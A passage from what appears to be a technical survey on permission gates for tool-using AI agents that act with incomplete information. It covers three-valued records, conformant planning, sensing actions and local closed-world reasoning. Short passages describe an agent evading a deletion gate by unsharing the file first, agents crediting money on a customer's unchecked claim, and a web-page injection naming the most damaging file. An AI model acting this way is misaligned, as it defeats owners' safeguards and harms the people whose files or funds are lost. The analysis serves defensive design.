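The initial theory W₀ entails only what is true in every possible state. The condition is false in the last row, so W₀ does not entail it, and the definition requires nothing for the file thesis. The same holds for every other file the agent has not seen or heard of, so deleting everything in the folder satisfies the constraint.

If the agent had known about thesis at the start, it would have had to protect the file. Taking the definition literally, listing the folder later does not help, because W₀ is still the theory the agent started with. The violation function does not catch the loss either. A gate that computes the effects of remove_dir from its record finds deletions only for the files on record, so there is no effect on thesis to test.

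The definition can be repaired by applying it to each possible state separately. Let S₀ be the set of possible initial states. For each s in S₀, let sⱼ be the state that the first j calls would produce if the world started in s. The sequence of calls satisfies the repaired constraint if, for every s in S₀, every step j and every substitution θ,

if s ⊨ Cθ, then sⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The original definition protects an instance only if it is true in all possible states, while the repaired definition protects it in each state where it is true. When the initial state is fully known, the set of possible states S₀ has only one member, so the two definitions agree.

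Under the repaired definition, the first row of the table is a violation, because the condition is true at the start and false after the call. The agent is therefore not allowed to remove the folder unless it first copies it to the backup drive with a tool that copies whatever the folder contains. The condition then stays true in each of the first three rows, although the agent never learns what the folder contained. Golden and colleagues' planner relies on the same kind of effect when it uses a single UNIX command to make every file in a folder readable to a group, without listing the files.

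Under the repaired constraints, an agent with little information may be able to do very little. Suppose a constraint protects the contents of every file, and the agent wants to save its results as summary.txt. A file with that name might already exist, and saving would overwrite it, so the save is a violation until the agent has checked that the name is unused. The repaired constraints, like the original ones, never contradict each other.

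### Proofs from the wrong initial state

Proving a policy safe in advance does not solve this problem. The airline's repaired policy blocks change_flights(r) if the record contains sold_basic(r). Suppose a third customer bought reservation r3 in basic economy through a travel agency, which passed on the current cabin but not the original fare. The record then lacks sold_basic(r3), so the agent can upgrade r3 to economy and change the flights, which the policy should prevent.

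A search from the recorded state finds no sequence of calls that leads to both sold_basic(r) and changed(r) for any reservation. This result is correct for the recorded state because no schema adds sold_basic(r3), but the proof assumes that r3 was never a basic economy ticket. A later audit that relied on the same record would also find no violation.

The inductive invariant, that no reservation has both sold_basic(r) and changed(r), can also fail when the record is incomplete, even though its main step covers any number of reservations. That step relies on change_flights(r) adding changed(r) only if sold_basic(r) is false, but the gate establishes only that sold_basic(r) is not on record. If the precondition were positive, such as sold_flexible(r), the step would hold for the actual reservations too, since a ticket has only one original fare.

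A designer can find the gap before deployment by modeling the record and the world as two separate states. The preconditions then refer to the record, the forbidden outcome refers to the world, and the search starts from every possible state of the world. It finds the upgrade and the flight change as soon as it tries a world in which r3 was a basic economy ticket. With u unknown facts, there can be up to 2ᵘ starting states, and more if there are objects that nobody has recorded.

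### How often agents act on unchecked facts

Some evidence of how often this happens comes from customer service. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge*, from which Lim and colleagues took their 97 tasks. The agent has to infer the state of the bank's database from tool outputs and what the customer says. The best combination of model and search method solved 25.5% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations.

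About 4% of failures came from agents trusting the customer. In one task, the agent files a dispute, and the system reports it as under review. The customer then claims that all disputes have been approved and asks for the money, and many agents credit it without checking. A gate with the positive precondition approved(dispute) would block the credit, as long as a customer's claim cannot add approved(dispute) to the record.

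Another 5% or so came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a credit limit increase while the customer has a dispute pending, yet many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. A gate could require `not pending_dispute(c)` before the agent requests an increase for customer `c`. Because this precondition is negative, it would also pass if an earlier dispute were missing from the record.

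The largest of the four groups of failures that Shi and colleagues describe combines inefficient searching with unwarranted assumptions, and accounts for about 23% of failures. One customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assume the question is about credit cards and recommend several, although the bank's documents also describe referral programs for other accounts. "No other account pays more" is a universal condition, so an agent that has looked only at credit cards cannot establish it. A gate would not catch this mistake, because the recommendation is text, not a tool call.

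These figures are shares of failed runs, and roughly four in five runs failed when agents had to search for the documents themselves. If the causes were spread evenly, trusting the customer would explain failure in about 3 of every 100 runs, and unwarranted assumptions in fewer than 19, since that group also includes inefficient searches. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may check more often. Missing information was only part of the difficulty, since the best model solved only 39.7% of the tasks even when given exactly the necessary documents.

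## Recording unknown facts and planning for every possible initial state

Under the closed-world assumption, an unchecked fact looks the same in the record as one that was checked and found false. The simplest fix is to list both the facts known to be true and the facts known to be false, and have the gate treat every other fact as unknown.

### A record with three values

In 1997, Chitta Baral and Tran Cao Son introduced the 0-approximation, a way to update such a record. *A State-Based Regression Formulation for Domains with Sensing Actions and Incomplete Information* (Tuan, Baral and Son, 2006) presents it for actions in the STRIPS format. The recorded state is a pair ⟨T, F⟩, where T contains the facts known to be true and F the facts known to be false. No fact may be in both sets, and a fact in neither set is unknown.

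A call is executable only if every fact that its preconditions require is in T and every fact that they exclude is in F. After the call, the new record is

T′ = (T − Delete) ∪ Add,
F′ = (F − Add) ∪ Delete.

The first line is the old update rule, and the second applies the same rule to F with the add and delete lists swapped. A fact cannot be on both lists, because it would end up in both T′ and F′. If a tool moves a file to the folder it is already in, the gate therefore has to remove that location from the delete list before it updates the record.

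Take the cleanup agent whose owner listed the files and their backups but never checked which files were shared:

T₀ = {file(notes), file(draft), file(budget), backed_up(budget)},
F₀ = {backed_up(notes), backed_up(draft)}.

Under the closed-world assumption, the gate allowed delete(budget). Now it blocks the call because shared(budget) is not in F₀. It still allows back_up(notes), which moves backed_up(notes) from F to T. The gate fails closed when a fact is unknown, whether the precondition is positive or negative, so the wording of a schema no longer affects the result.

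Recording shared(f) in F serves the same purpose as adding the fact confirmed_unshared(f), but with less risk of error. Any tool that shares a file has shared(f) on its add list, so the update automatically removes shared(f) from F. With the extra fact, someone must also remember to put confirmed_unshared(f) on the tool's delete list. The information still has to be collected in either case.

### When three values are enough

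A gate is sound if it never allows a call whose preconditions fail in some possible state, and complete if it never blocks a call whose preconditions hold in every possible state. A gate can trivially be sound by blocking every call, or complete by allowing every call. The three-valued gate is sound whenever its entries and effect lists are correct. Whether it is also complete depends on the form of the agent's information.

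The three facts about sharing allow 8 states, and a three-valued record of them can take 3³ = 27 forms. To describe any possible information about the files, a gate would need to store a set of possible states, and there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets. With all nine facts of the cleanup example, there are 512 states, 19,683 three-valued records and about 10¹⁵⁴ non-empty sets. *Regression with respect to sensing actions and partial states* (2004), an earlier paper by the same three authors, accepts that three values miss certain plans in exchange for this smaller space.

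A three-valued record cannot describe, for example, the set of seven states in which at least one of the three files is shared. The closest three-valued record marks all three facts as unknown, which also allows the eighth state, where no file is shared. If the agent later learns that notes and draft are not shared, then budget must be shared, but the record still lists shared(budget) as unknown. If a tool that notifies a file's other users requires shared(f), the gate would block a call to it on budget, even though the call is safe.

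Tuan and colleagues prove that if the initial information is a list of single facts and no action has conditional effects, a plan works according to the three-valued record exactly when it works according to the full set of possible states.

The proof uses the fact that such a record describes a set of states in which each unknown fact can be true or false independently of the others. If a precondition concerns an unknown fact, it fails in some possible state, so a sound gate has to block the call. If every precondition is known to hold, the call has the same effects in all possible states, making each fact on the add list true and each fact on the delete list false. The remaining unknown facts are still independent, so the new record again describes the possible states exactly, and the same argument applies to the next call.

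The preconditions must also be plain lists of facts. Suppose an agent may wipe a test database if it has a ticket, and a live database if it has a manager's approval:

(test(db) ∧ ticket) ∨ (¬test(db) ∧ approval).

The agent has both the ticket and the approval, but nobody recorded what the database is for. The condition holds whatever the database is for, but the gate still blocks the call. Under the usual three-valued rules, an "or" is true only if one of its parts is known to be true, and here both parts are unknown. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) also uses these rules. The designer can avoid this by writing a separate schema for an agent that holds both documents.

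### Conditional effects and the K₀ translation

Unknown facts cause more trouble when they determine what a call does. The tool empty_trash deletes every file in the trash. If nobody knows whether draft is in the trash, nobody will know after the call whether it is still on the disk.

Palacios and Geffner (2009), in *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, handle such effects by rewriting the schemas. Their basic translation, K₀, replaces each fact L with two facts about the available information: KL means that L is known to be true, and K¬L that L is known to be false. A precondition L becomes KL, and a precondition "not L" becomes K¬L. A conditional effect "if C, then L" becomes two rules:

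- The support rule: if KC holds, add KL.
- The cancellation rule: if K¬C does not hold, delete K¬L.

The support rule records a new fact when its cause is certain. The cancellation rule withdraws an old entry when its opposite may have come about. For empty_trash and the file draft, C is in_trash(draft) and L is ¬file(draft). If draft was on the disk before the call, the rules give:

| Record of in_trash(draft) | Record of file(draft) after the call |
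|---|---|
| True | False |
| False | True, as before |
| Unknown | Unknown |

Without the cancellation rule, the last row would still read "true", and the agent could then erase the backup of a file that no longer exists.

The closed-world assumption is harmless in the translated problem. If Kshared(budget) is missing from the record, then budget is not known to be shared. The translated initial state is therefore complete, even though the original is not, so an ordinary gate or classical planner can use the new schemas without being reprogrammed.

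The K₀ translation was made for conformant planning, the search for a fixed sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state without any observations. Palacios and Geffner prove that K₀ is sound, meaning that any plan a classical planner finds for the translated problem is a conformant plan for the original one. They also prove that K₀ yields exactly the plans that the 0-approximation accepts, so it is incomplete and can miss some conformant plans.

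### A backup on one of two servers

Suppose a nightly job stored a copy of the file thesis on server A or server B, but not both, and nobody knows which. The owner allows the agent to delete the original only if server C has a copy. The fact on(x) means that server x has a copy. The tool copy(x, y) has a conditional effect. If on(x) holds, the tool adds on(y), and otherwise it does nothing.

The agent calls copy(A, C) and then copy(B, C). The first call puts a copy on C if the existing copy is on A, and the second does so if it is on B. Server C ends up with a copy in either possible state, so deleting the original is safe.

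The three-valued record does not reflect this. At the start, on(A) and on(B) are unknown and on(C) is false. The support rule for copy(A, C) does not apply, because on(A) is not known to be true. The cancellation rule does apply, because on(A) is not known to be false, so on(C) becomes unknown. The second call leaves on(C) unknown for the same reason, and the gate blocks the deletion no matter how many times the two calls are repeated.

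What the record lacks is the connection between the facts. Palacios and Geffner restore it with tags. A tag t is an assumption about the initial state, and the entry KL/t means "if t was true at the start, L is true now". The gate applies the support and cancellation rules separately under each tag. With the tags on(A) and on(B), the record of on(C) develops as follows:

| After | Without an assumption | Assuming on(A) at the start | Assuming on(B) at the start |
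|---|---|---|---|
| Start | False | False | False |
| copy(A, C) | Unknown | True | False |
| copy(B, C) | Unknown | True | True |
| Merge | True | True | True |

The last step, a merge, is reasoning by cases. If on(C) is true under both tags, and at least one of the tags was true at the start, then on(C) is true. A merge runs no tool and changes only the record. The gate can perform it whenever a precondition would otherwise be unknown.

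A merge is valid only if the initial information guarantees that at least one of its tags is true. If the nightly job can fail or sometimes uses a fourth server, the merge above would lead the agent to rely on a copy that does not exist and delete the original. Whoever enters the tags is therefore vouching that the list of cases is complete. Using the closed-world assumption means vouching for completeness about every fact at once, whereas a merge limits this to one question and lists the cases where a reviewer can find them.

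Tags also rule out plans that only seem to cover every case. In Palacios and Geffner's example, a robot has to bring an object to location 3 and does not know whether it is at location 1 or 2. The robot can try to pick it up at 1, drop whatever it holds at 3, try again at 2, and drop again at 3. If the robot instead tried both locations before going to 3, it would leave an object from location 1 at location 2, because in this example a robot that tries to pick something up with a full hand puts down what it holds. Under the tag for location 1, the record for this shorter plan shows the object in the robot's hand after the first attempt but not after the second, so the merge fails.

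### Conformant width

If the gate uses one tag for every possible initial state, the translation is complete as well as sound. This works well when there are few states. Palacios and Geffner tested it on a robot that starts in an unknown corner of a grid and has to reach the center without sensing its position. On a grid of size 24, a classical planner solved the translated problem in 0.7 seconds. Of two planners built for unknown initial states, one took 321 seconds and the other did not finish in two hours. But on problems with about a million possible initial states, the translation ran out of memory.

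Far fewer tags often suffice, because most of the unknown facts don't affect a given precondition. Suppose 100 files each have a copy on one of ten servers. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible initial states, but whether the file thesis reaches server C depends only on where its copy was. Ten tags cover the possible locations of thesis, and 1,000 cover those of all the files. Ten tags are still enough for thesis if several servers may hold a copy. That allows 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, but a sequence of calls that works when only one server has a copy also works when others have one too.

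Palacios and Geffner measure this with conformant width. For each fact in a precondition or goal, they collect the uncertain statements that can affect it through conditional effects, such as "the copy is on A or on B". The fact's width is, roughly, the smallest number of these statements whose cases the gate must combine to settle the others. The problem's width is the largest width of any of these facts. In the example with 100 files, the width is 1. If a fact depended on two unrelated yes-or-no questions, the width would be 2 and the gate would need four tags. The number of tags can grow exponentially with the width, but for any fixed width it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

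Of the 15 benchmark domains that Palacios and Geffner list, ten have width 1. In three others, including one about stacking blocks, all the unknown facts influence each other, so the width equals the number of unknown facts. In the remaining two, a robot that can hold only one object has to collect several from unknown places, and the width grows with the number of objects. The robot can pick up an object only if its hand is empty, which depends on where the earlier objects were. An agent copying files to a nearly full backup drive has the same difficulty, because whether the fifth file fits may depend on which of the first four existed.

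A designer can use a translation that combines only one statement at a time, even when the problem's width is greater. The translation remains sound, but it blocks some safe calls. It may still be enough for the task, since a planner needs only one plan that the translation accepts.

### How hard it is to find a conformant plan

A gate tracks the calls an agent makes, but a planner has to find a sequence of calls that reaches the goal. A sequence of actions is a conformant plan if, from every possible initial state, each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal holds at the end.

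Haslum and Jonsson (1999) prove in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* that deciding whether a plan exists that works from every possible initial state is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is defined like PSPACE, except that memory may grow exponentially with the size of the input. The planner must search through sets of possible states instead of single states. With n facts there are 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states, and writing down one set can take 2ⁿ bits. Each action turns a set into exactly one set, so a shortest plan never returns to the same set, but it may pass through a large share of them.

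Haslum and Jonsson's proof uses actions with random outcomes. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) shows that the problem is just as hard when every action is deterministic and only the initial state is unknown. Conditional effects make it this hard. Haslum and Jonsson find that with deterministic actions and no conditional effects, the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same class as with a known initial state. Every action then does the same thing in all possible states, so the planner can summarize a long sequence of actions in little memory.

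The three-valued record also makes short plans easier to find. Tu and colleagues prove that planning with it is NP-complete if plan length is limited, so finding a plan may take a long time, but checking a proposed one is quick. With full sets of possible states, even checking a plan is hard, because it requires searching for an initial state from which the plan fails.

A gate's schemas can be tested in advance by modeling the record and the world as two separate states. This is easier than conformant planning because the test only has to find one initial state that leads to a violation, while a conformant plan has to work from every possible initial state. With a three-valued record and deterministic actions, the search for a violation therefore stays within PSPACE.

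### When no sequence of calls works

Often no conformant plan exists. Tu and colleagues describe a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The window is shut, but the robot doesn't know whether it is locked. Flipping the lock reverses its state, so no number of flips guarantees a locked window, and the robot has to check the lock first. An agent with a tool that toggles a folder between public and private has the same problem if it doesn't know the current setting.

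The cleanup agent has no conformant plan for deleting anything. Neither of its tools affects sharing, so all three facts about sharing stay unknown and the gate blocks every deletion. Each deletion would be wrong in some possible state, so the gate is not incomplete here. The agent needs more information, and a better method of reasoning would not help.

Sometimes an agent can set an unknown fact to the value it needs instead of finding out what it is. If nobody knows whether a file has a backup, the agent can call back_up(f) to make one. With authorization conditions, this lets the agent get around the restriction. Suppose it also has a tool unshare(f), with shared(f) on its delete list. The agent calls unshare(budget), the record now lists shared(budget) as false, and the gate allows the deletion. The record is correct, but the colleague still loses the file. The owner wanted to protect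 files that were shared when the agent started, so the schema needs a separate fact for that, which no tool can change. The airline needed the fact sold_basic(r) for the same reason.

Palacios and Geffner's main results also assume that all uncertainty lies in the initial state and that every action is deterministic. A three-valued record can handle one kind of random effect. If a tool may leave a fact true or false regardless of everything else, the gate can remove the fact from both T and F. Haslum and Jonsson note that the record stays exact under such effects, which only destroy information. If the outcomes are linked, for instance because a file ends up in one of two folders, the record again loses the connection between them.

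The methods also need a fixed list of objects. If a call names the file `thesis` and the record contains nothing about it, the facts about `thesis` are unknown and the gate blocks the call. But `remove_dir(d)` names only a folder, so it can still delete a file that nobody listed, just as it could when facts were recorded only as true or false.

### Probabilities and a threshold

A sound gate blocks a call whether the chance that a precondition is false is one in a million or one in two. A designer can instead assign a probability to each possible state and have the gate allow a call when its preconditions are likely enough to hold, for example with at least 99.9% probability. The gate is then no longer sound, but the agent can do more useful work.

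On the disk with 20 shared files among 100,000, a random file has a 99.98% chance of being unshared, so every deletion would pass. An agent that deletes 100 random files has about a 2% chance of deleting a shared one, but an agent that clears the disk deletes all 20. A threshold for single calls therefore does not limit the total risk. The gate would also have to add up the risks of all calls and stop at a cap, as Ray's gate does with sums of money.

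Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, built a program outside the language model that keeps such probabilities. Let b(s) be the probability of state s before an action a, after which the agent observes o. The program makes two updates:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),
b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′) / η.

The first computes the probability of each state after the action. For a deterministic tool, it applies the effect list to each possible state and transfers that state's probability to the resulting state. The second raises the probability of states in which the observation was likely, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

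One test is a classic puzzle with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the safe door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. If both doors are equally likely to be safe at first, one signal raises the probability that the indicated door is safe to 85%, and a second matching signal raises it to 97%. If p is the probability that a door is safe, opening it earns 110p − 100 points on average, which is worthwhile only if p is above about 91%.

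Without these probabilities, the older model GPT-4o opened a door at once in all 40 games and was right in 32. A version that described its own uncertainty in words did the same. When the program supplied the probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and was right in 38 games, but in a separate run of the same setup it was right in only 21 of 25. On a larger task with 64 possible states, in which the agent attacks a network of six computers, the differences in score were too small to distinguish from chance. The program only informs the model, which can still open a door at a probability of 60%, whereas a gate with a 91% threshold would prevent that.

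The gate should not treat a high probability as certainty. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent that works with hidden facts. A controller that tracked the probabilities of those facts took about 28 minutes per task, while one that treated the most likely state as certain got caught in loops and took 239 minutes.

The calculation also needs a prior, the probability of each state before the agent has observed anything. Chattopadhayay and Halder supplied a prior with each task, using even odds for the doors and, for the network, the most even distribution that fits the given information. They planned a test with a wrong prior but did not run it, and they state that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give an agent in a simulated household equal probabilities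 for every place an object could be, which is justified because the game places objects at random.

The figure of 20 in 100,000 is an average, and on a real disk a budget in a team's folder is far more likely to be shared than a temporary file. A language model could estimate the probability for each file. In the coding simulation, a model estimated the probabilities of each action's outcomes. But Claude wrote the simulated world, including the true probabilities, and also played the models that estimated them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a model would estimate probabilities for a disk it had no part in creating.

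A separate probability for each fact is not enough either, because it leaves out how the facts are connected. In the example with the servers, on(A) and on(B) each have a probability of 50%. A gate that treats them as independent computes a 75% chance of a copy on C after both calls, although the copy is certain to be there. The same gate can also underestimate a risk. If each of two backups has a 1% chance of being unreadable, it computes a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are, but if they are on the same drive, the chance may be close to 1 in 100. A three-valued record also ignores these connections, but its errors only lead to blocked calls.

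Planning with a threshold is harder still. Rintanen explains that if the agent can observe nothing, no algorithm can decide for every problem whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal with at least a given probability. A longer sequence may always raise the probability a little further, so a planner can't safely stop searching at any length. A gate doesn't have this problem because it only compares one number with the threshold.

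Relying on an average is also a security risk, because an attacker does not pick files at random. An instruction hidden in a web page can name the one file whose loss would do the most damage. The gate would still use the whole-disk average of 99.98% and allow the deletion.

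## Sensing before acting and knowing when a list is complete

The cleanup agent cannot safely delete anything while nobody knows which files are shared, but it could check. Most computer systems have commands that report facts without changing them, such as one that shows who has access to a file. In planning, these are called sensing actions.

### Sensing actions and conditional plans

In the planning language of Tuan and colleagues, a sensing action has preconditions like any other action. Instead of an add list and a delete list, it has a list of facts that it reveals. The cleanup agent could use this one:

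| Sensing action | Preconditions | Reveals |
|---|---|---|
| check_sharing(f) | file(f) | shared(f) |

The recorded state is again a pair ⟨T, F⟩ of facts known to be true and facts known to be false. If an action reveals one unknown fact p, the next record is either

⟨T ∪ {p}, F⟩ or ⟨T, F ∪ {p}⟩.

A sensing action changes nothing in the world, so all earlier entries stay as they were. An action that reveals k unknown facts has 2ᵏ possible results. A planner has to prepare for all of them, while a gate only stores the result that comes back.

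A conditional plan starts with a sensing action a and then branches:

a; case(φ₁ → c₁, …, φₙ → cₙ).

The conditions φ₁ to φₙ are mutually exclusive, and c₁ to cₙ are conditional plans. The agent executes a and continues with the branch whose condition holds in the new record. If no condition holds, the plan fails. A plan solves a problem if the goal holds in every record the plan can end in.

No plan can guarantee that the agent will delete notes, because notes may turn out to be shared. But the owner can ask the agent to deal with every file, either by deleting it or by putting it on a list for the owner to review. Suppose a tool flag(f) does the latter, and both delete(f) and flag(f) add the fact handled(f). This plan always achieves handled(notes):

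```
check_sharing(notes);
case( not shared(notes) → back_up(notes); delete(notes),
      shared(notes)     → flag(notes) )
```

If notes is not shared, the first call puts shared(notes) in F. The backup then moves backed_up(notes) from F to T, and all three preconditions of delete(notes) hold. If notes is shared, an agent following the plan never proposes a deletion.

The agent can handle all three files by running three such plans in a row. There are eight possible outcomes, but the written plan needs only three case statements because each file's plan works whatever happened to the others. If the files depended on each other, for example because the backup drive had room for only one copy, the plan might need a branch for every combination of outcomes.

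An agent built on a language model doesn't have to write out a plan with branches. It can call check_sharing(notes), read the result and decide what to do next. But if it does write out the plan, a verifier can check every branch before the first call, as Soteria does.

### How hard it is to plan with observations

Rintanen determined how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to reach its goal from every possible initial state. The answer depends on what the agent can observe and on whether its actions have random outcomes:

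| The agent observes | Deterministic actions | Random outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some facts | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the size of the input. For 2-EXP, the exponent may itself be exponential. In Rintanen's model, the same facts are always visible, but observations that depend on the last action can be translated into this model efficiently.

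If all tools are deterministic, planning with some observations is in the same complexity class as planning with none. A deterministic action turns each possible state into exactly one state, and an observation only divides the possible states among the plan's branches, so the branches together never contain more possible states than there were at the start. Actions with random outcomes remove this limit because they can add new possible states after an observation has ruled out old ones.

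These difficulties apply to plans that cover every case in advance. An agent can avoid them by planning a few steps, observing, and planning again, but it may then do something irreversible before finding out that it was a mistake. Golden and colleagues considered complete branching plans appropriate for critical tasks with irreversible actions, but they designed their own planner, XII, to alternate between planning and acting because the time needed for complete plans grows exponentially.

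### When a missing entry means false

The action check_sharing(f) gives the agent information about one named file. To confirm that every file in a folder has a backup, the agent also needs a complete list of the folder's files.

XII controlled a "softbot", a software agent that searched for and moved files with UNIX commands. Its record had two parts. One contained facts marked as true or false. The other contained local closed-world information, in statements of the form LCW(Φ), where Φ is a pattern with variables. The statement LCW(Φ) means that for every substitution θ,

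if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is in the record.

For example, LCW(in(f, old)) means that the record lists every file in the folder "old". To look up a fact, XII goes through three steps:

1. If the fact is in the record, return the value stored there.
2. If it is not, but an LCW statement covers it, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

XII therefore treats a missing fact as false only where it has a reason to believe that the list is complete.

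One such reason is running the command `ls -a`, which lists everything in a folder, including hidden files. XII's schema for the command requires, among other things, that the agent have permission to read the folder. The command's effect covers every file there, so XII automatically adds the matching LCW statement. Suppose the agent lists the folder "old" and sees notes, budget and thesis. The record gains three facts and the statement LCW(in(f, old)). A lookup of in(draft, old) now returns "false", although nobody entered that fact. Nobody could enter all such facts one by one, because infinitely many possible file names are absent from the folder.

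This is what the tool remove_dir(d) was missing. Suppose its precondition is that every file in d has a backup. The gate can now evaluate the condition as follows:

- It is true if the list of files in d is complete and every file on the list has a backup.
- It is false if some file is known to be in d and known to have no backup.
- Otherwise, it is unknown.

The earlier gate had only notes and budget on record, so it let the agent remove the folder, and thesis was lost. The new gate blocks the call because it has no LCW statement for the folder. After the agent lists the folder, the gate still blocks the call, but it can now report that thesis has no backup. The call passes once the agent backs up thesis. If the folder has subfolders, the agent must list each of those too, because remove_dir deletes them and `ls -a` shows only one level.

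Negative preconditions benefit in the same way. On the disk with 20 shared files among 100,000, confirming each unshared file required 99,980 entries. If the file server can list all shared files, 20 entries and the statement LCW(shared(f)) are enough. The record is almost as short as under the closed-world assumption, but it is now based on an observation.

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives an example in which the hidden condition is that only one person fits a description. A user asks the softbot to send budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU". The softbot has one Mitchell on record there, but there could be others, so it runs a command that lists every Mitchell at the university and records that the list is complete. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.

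Observing the right fact can also make up for a weakness of three-valued logic. In the earlier example, the gate stopped an agent from wiping a database that might have been a test or a live one, although the agent had the documents for both cases. De Giacomo and Levesque describe two solutions in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*. One is to look up the unknown facts at the right time, so that ordinary true-or-false evaluation is correct. The other is to restrict how conditions are written. For instance, they prove that three-valued evaluation is correct if no predicate appears both with and without a "not". The database rule violates this restriction because it contains both test(db) and ¬test(db).

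### How an agent loses a complete list

An LCW statement can stop being true as the agent works. In one of Golden and colleagues' examples, the softbot knows the length of every file in the folder "papers":

LCW(in(f, papers) ∧ length(f, n)).

If the softbot compresses one of the files, that file's length becomes unknown, which Golden and colleagues call information loss. If it moves a file of unknown length into the folder, the list of lengths is again incomplete, which they call domain growth. Moving a file out of the folder leaves the list complete, because the softbot still knows the lengths of the remaining files.

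XII can sometimes avoid the problem by reordering its actions, for example by compressing the file before it measures the lengths. It also has two special repairs:

- Enlarging means observing what is missing, such as the length of the new file.
- Shrinking means making sure that the affected file is not one the statement covers. If the statement is only about PostScript files, moving a text file into the folder does not affect it.

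A gate that checks one call at a time can delete an LCW statement when a call might make it false, and the agent then has to look again. This isn't necessary when the agent moves a known file into "old", because the effect list adds the new location to the record and the list of files in "old" stays complete. But a tool that unpacks an archive there may add files whose names nobody knew in advance, so its schema must cancel LCW(in(f, old)). If the schema writer forgets this, the gate treats the new files as absent and fails open, as it did under the closed-world assumption.

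Some actions give the agent complete information. After the agent deletes everything in a folder, it knows the folder is empty, even if it never listed the files.

XII relies on two assumptions. *The XII Planner*, by Weld, Golden and Etzioni, allows the agent's information to be incomplete but requires it to be correct. The 1994 paper also assumes that nobody else changes the files without the agent noticing. A later section drops both assumptions.

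### What complete lists save

Golden and colleagues introduced LCW statements partly to prevent redundant sensing. Suppose a softbot is looking for an Alaska Airlines flight under $80, and the airline has none. Unless the softbot knows that the airline's answer covers all its flights, it will then query every travel agency it can find, some more than once.

They tested the softbot on two sets of file searches and similar tasks:

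| Problems | LCW statements | Plans examined | Steps executed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Yes | 420 | 55 | 109 s |
| | No | 3,707 | 724 | 966 s |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 373 | 55 | 94 s |
| | No | 1,002 | 140 | 160 s |

LCW statements helped the softbot most on the set that included unsolvable problems. With them, it could determine that it had looked everywhere and stop. Without them, it kept searching and hit the 100-second time limit on eight problems in that set. Because the limit cut those searches short, the figures understate the difference that LCW statements made.

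*Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) continued this work and reports a larger reduction, with the method cutting the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred. A lookup took about 2 milliseconds. The method is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes returns "unknown" for a fact that it could have proved false, but it made over 99% of the desired inferences. If a gate blocks calls that depend on unknown facts, a missed inference leads to an unnecessary block or another look, but never to a wrongly allowed call.

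Later researchers removed the incompleteness for some kinds of record. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) presents a method that is sound, complete and still tractable, and that includes the softbot's method as a special case. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) does the same with a different representation, which also works when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

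Planning was the harder part. Shaked and Weld (2003) write in *Heuristics for Planning in Domains with Unbounded, Incomplete Information* that XII and its successor did not scale well and needed hand-written search rules for each domain. A language model now does the planning when it proposes calls, so the gate needs only the lookup and the updates.

### Probing before every call

When a gate cannot determine whether a precondition holds, it can also run a probe, which is a read-only check of the world. StateMirror, by Shan and colleagues, does this for coding agents. It checks each call against the current state of the files instead of a recorded state.

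To find out how often such checks are needed, Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in Python projects. In 1,931 runs (43.9%), at least one tool call relied on a false assumption, such as that a certain file existed. The share was 46.6% among the 3,560 failed runs and 32.3% among the successful ones. About 43% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders, 42% Python modules and names, and most of the rest the format of the tool call.

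When a command failed for this reason and the agent later got it right, recovering took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the command.

StateMirror derives the preconditions from the call itself. Suppose an agent is about to run a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. StateMirror parses the script without running it and extracts two preconditions: a package called dvc exists, and it defines the name DVC. The probe finds the package but not the name, so StateMirror returns a warning that identifies the missing name. The preconditions also depend on the operation. Reading a file requires the file to exist, but creating one generally requires only the parent folder.

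Shan and colleagues tested the detector on 2,508 calls that experts had labeled, of which 1,401 rested on a false assumption. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, recall is the share of false assumptions that the method found, and F1 combines the two:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.50 ms |
| Same preconditions, without probes | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |
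| Best language model as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.73 s |

The version without probes treats every precondition it extracts as false. It raised 995 false alarms, compared with 64 for StateMirror, so probing the files removed most of them. The probes are usually fast, though 5% of checks took longer than 307 milliseconds and the slowest took almost 12 seconds.

Asking a language model before every call would have used more tokens than it saved. The judges used at least 1,900 tokens per call, while the recoveries that Shan and colleagues measured used 39.3 million tokens in total, or about 325 for each of the 120,801 calls in the study.

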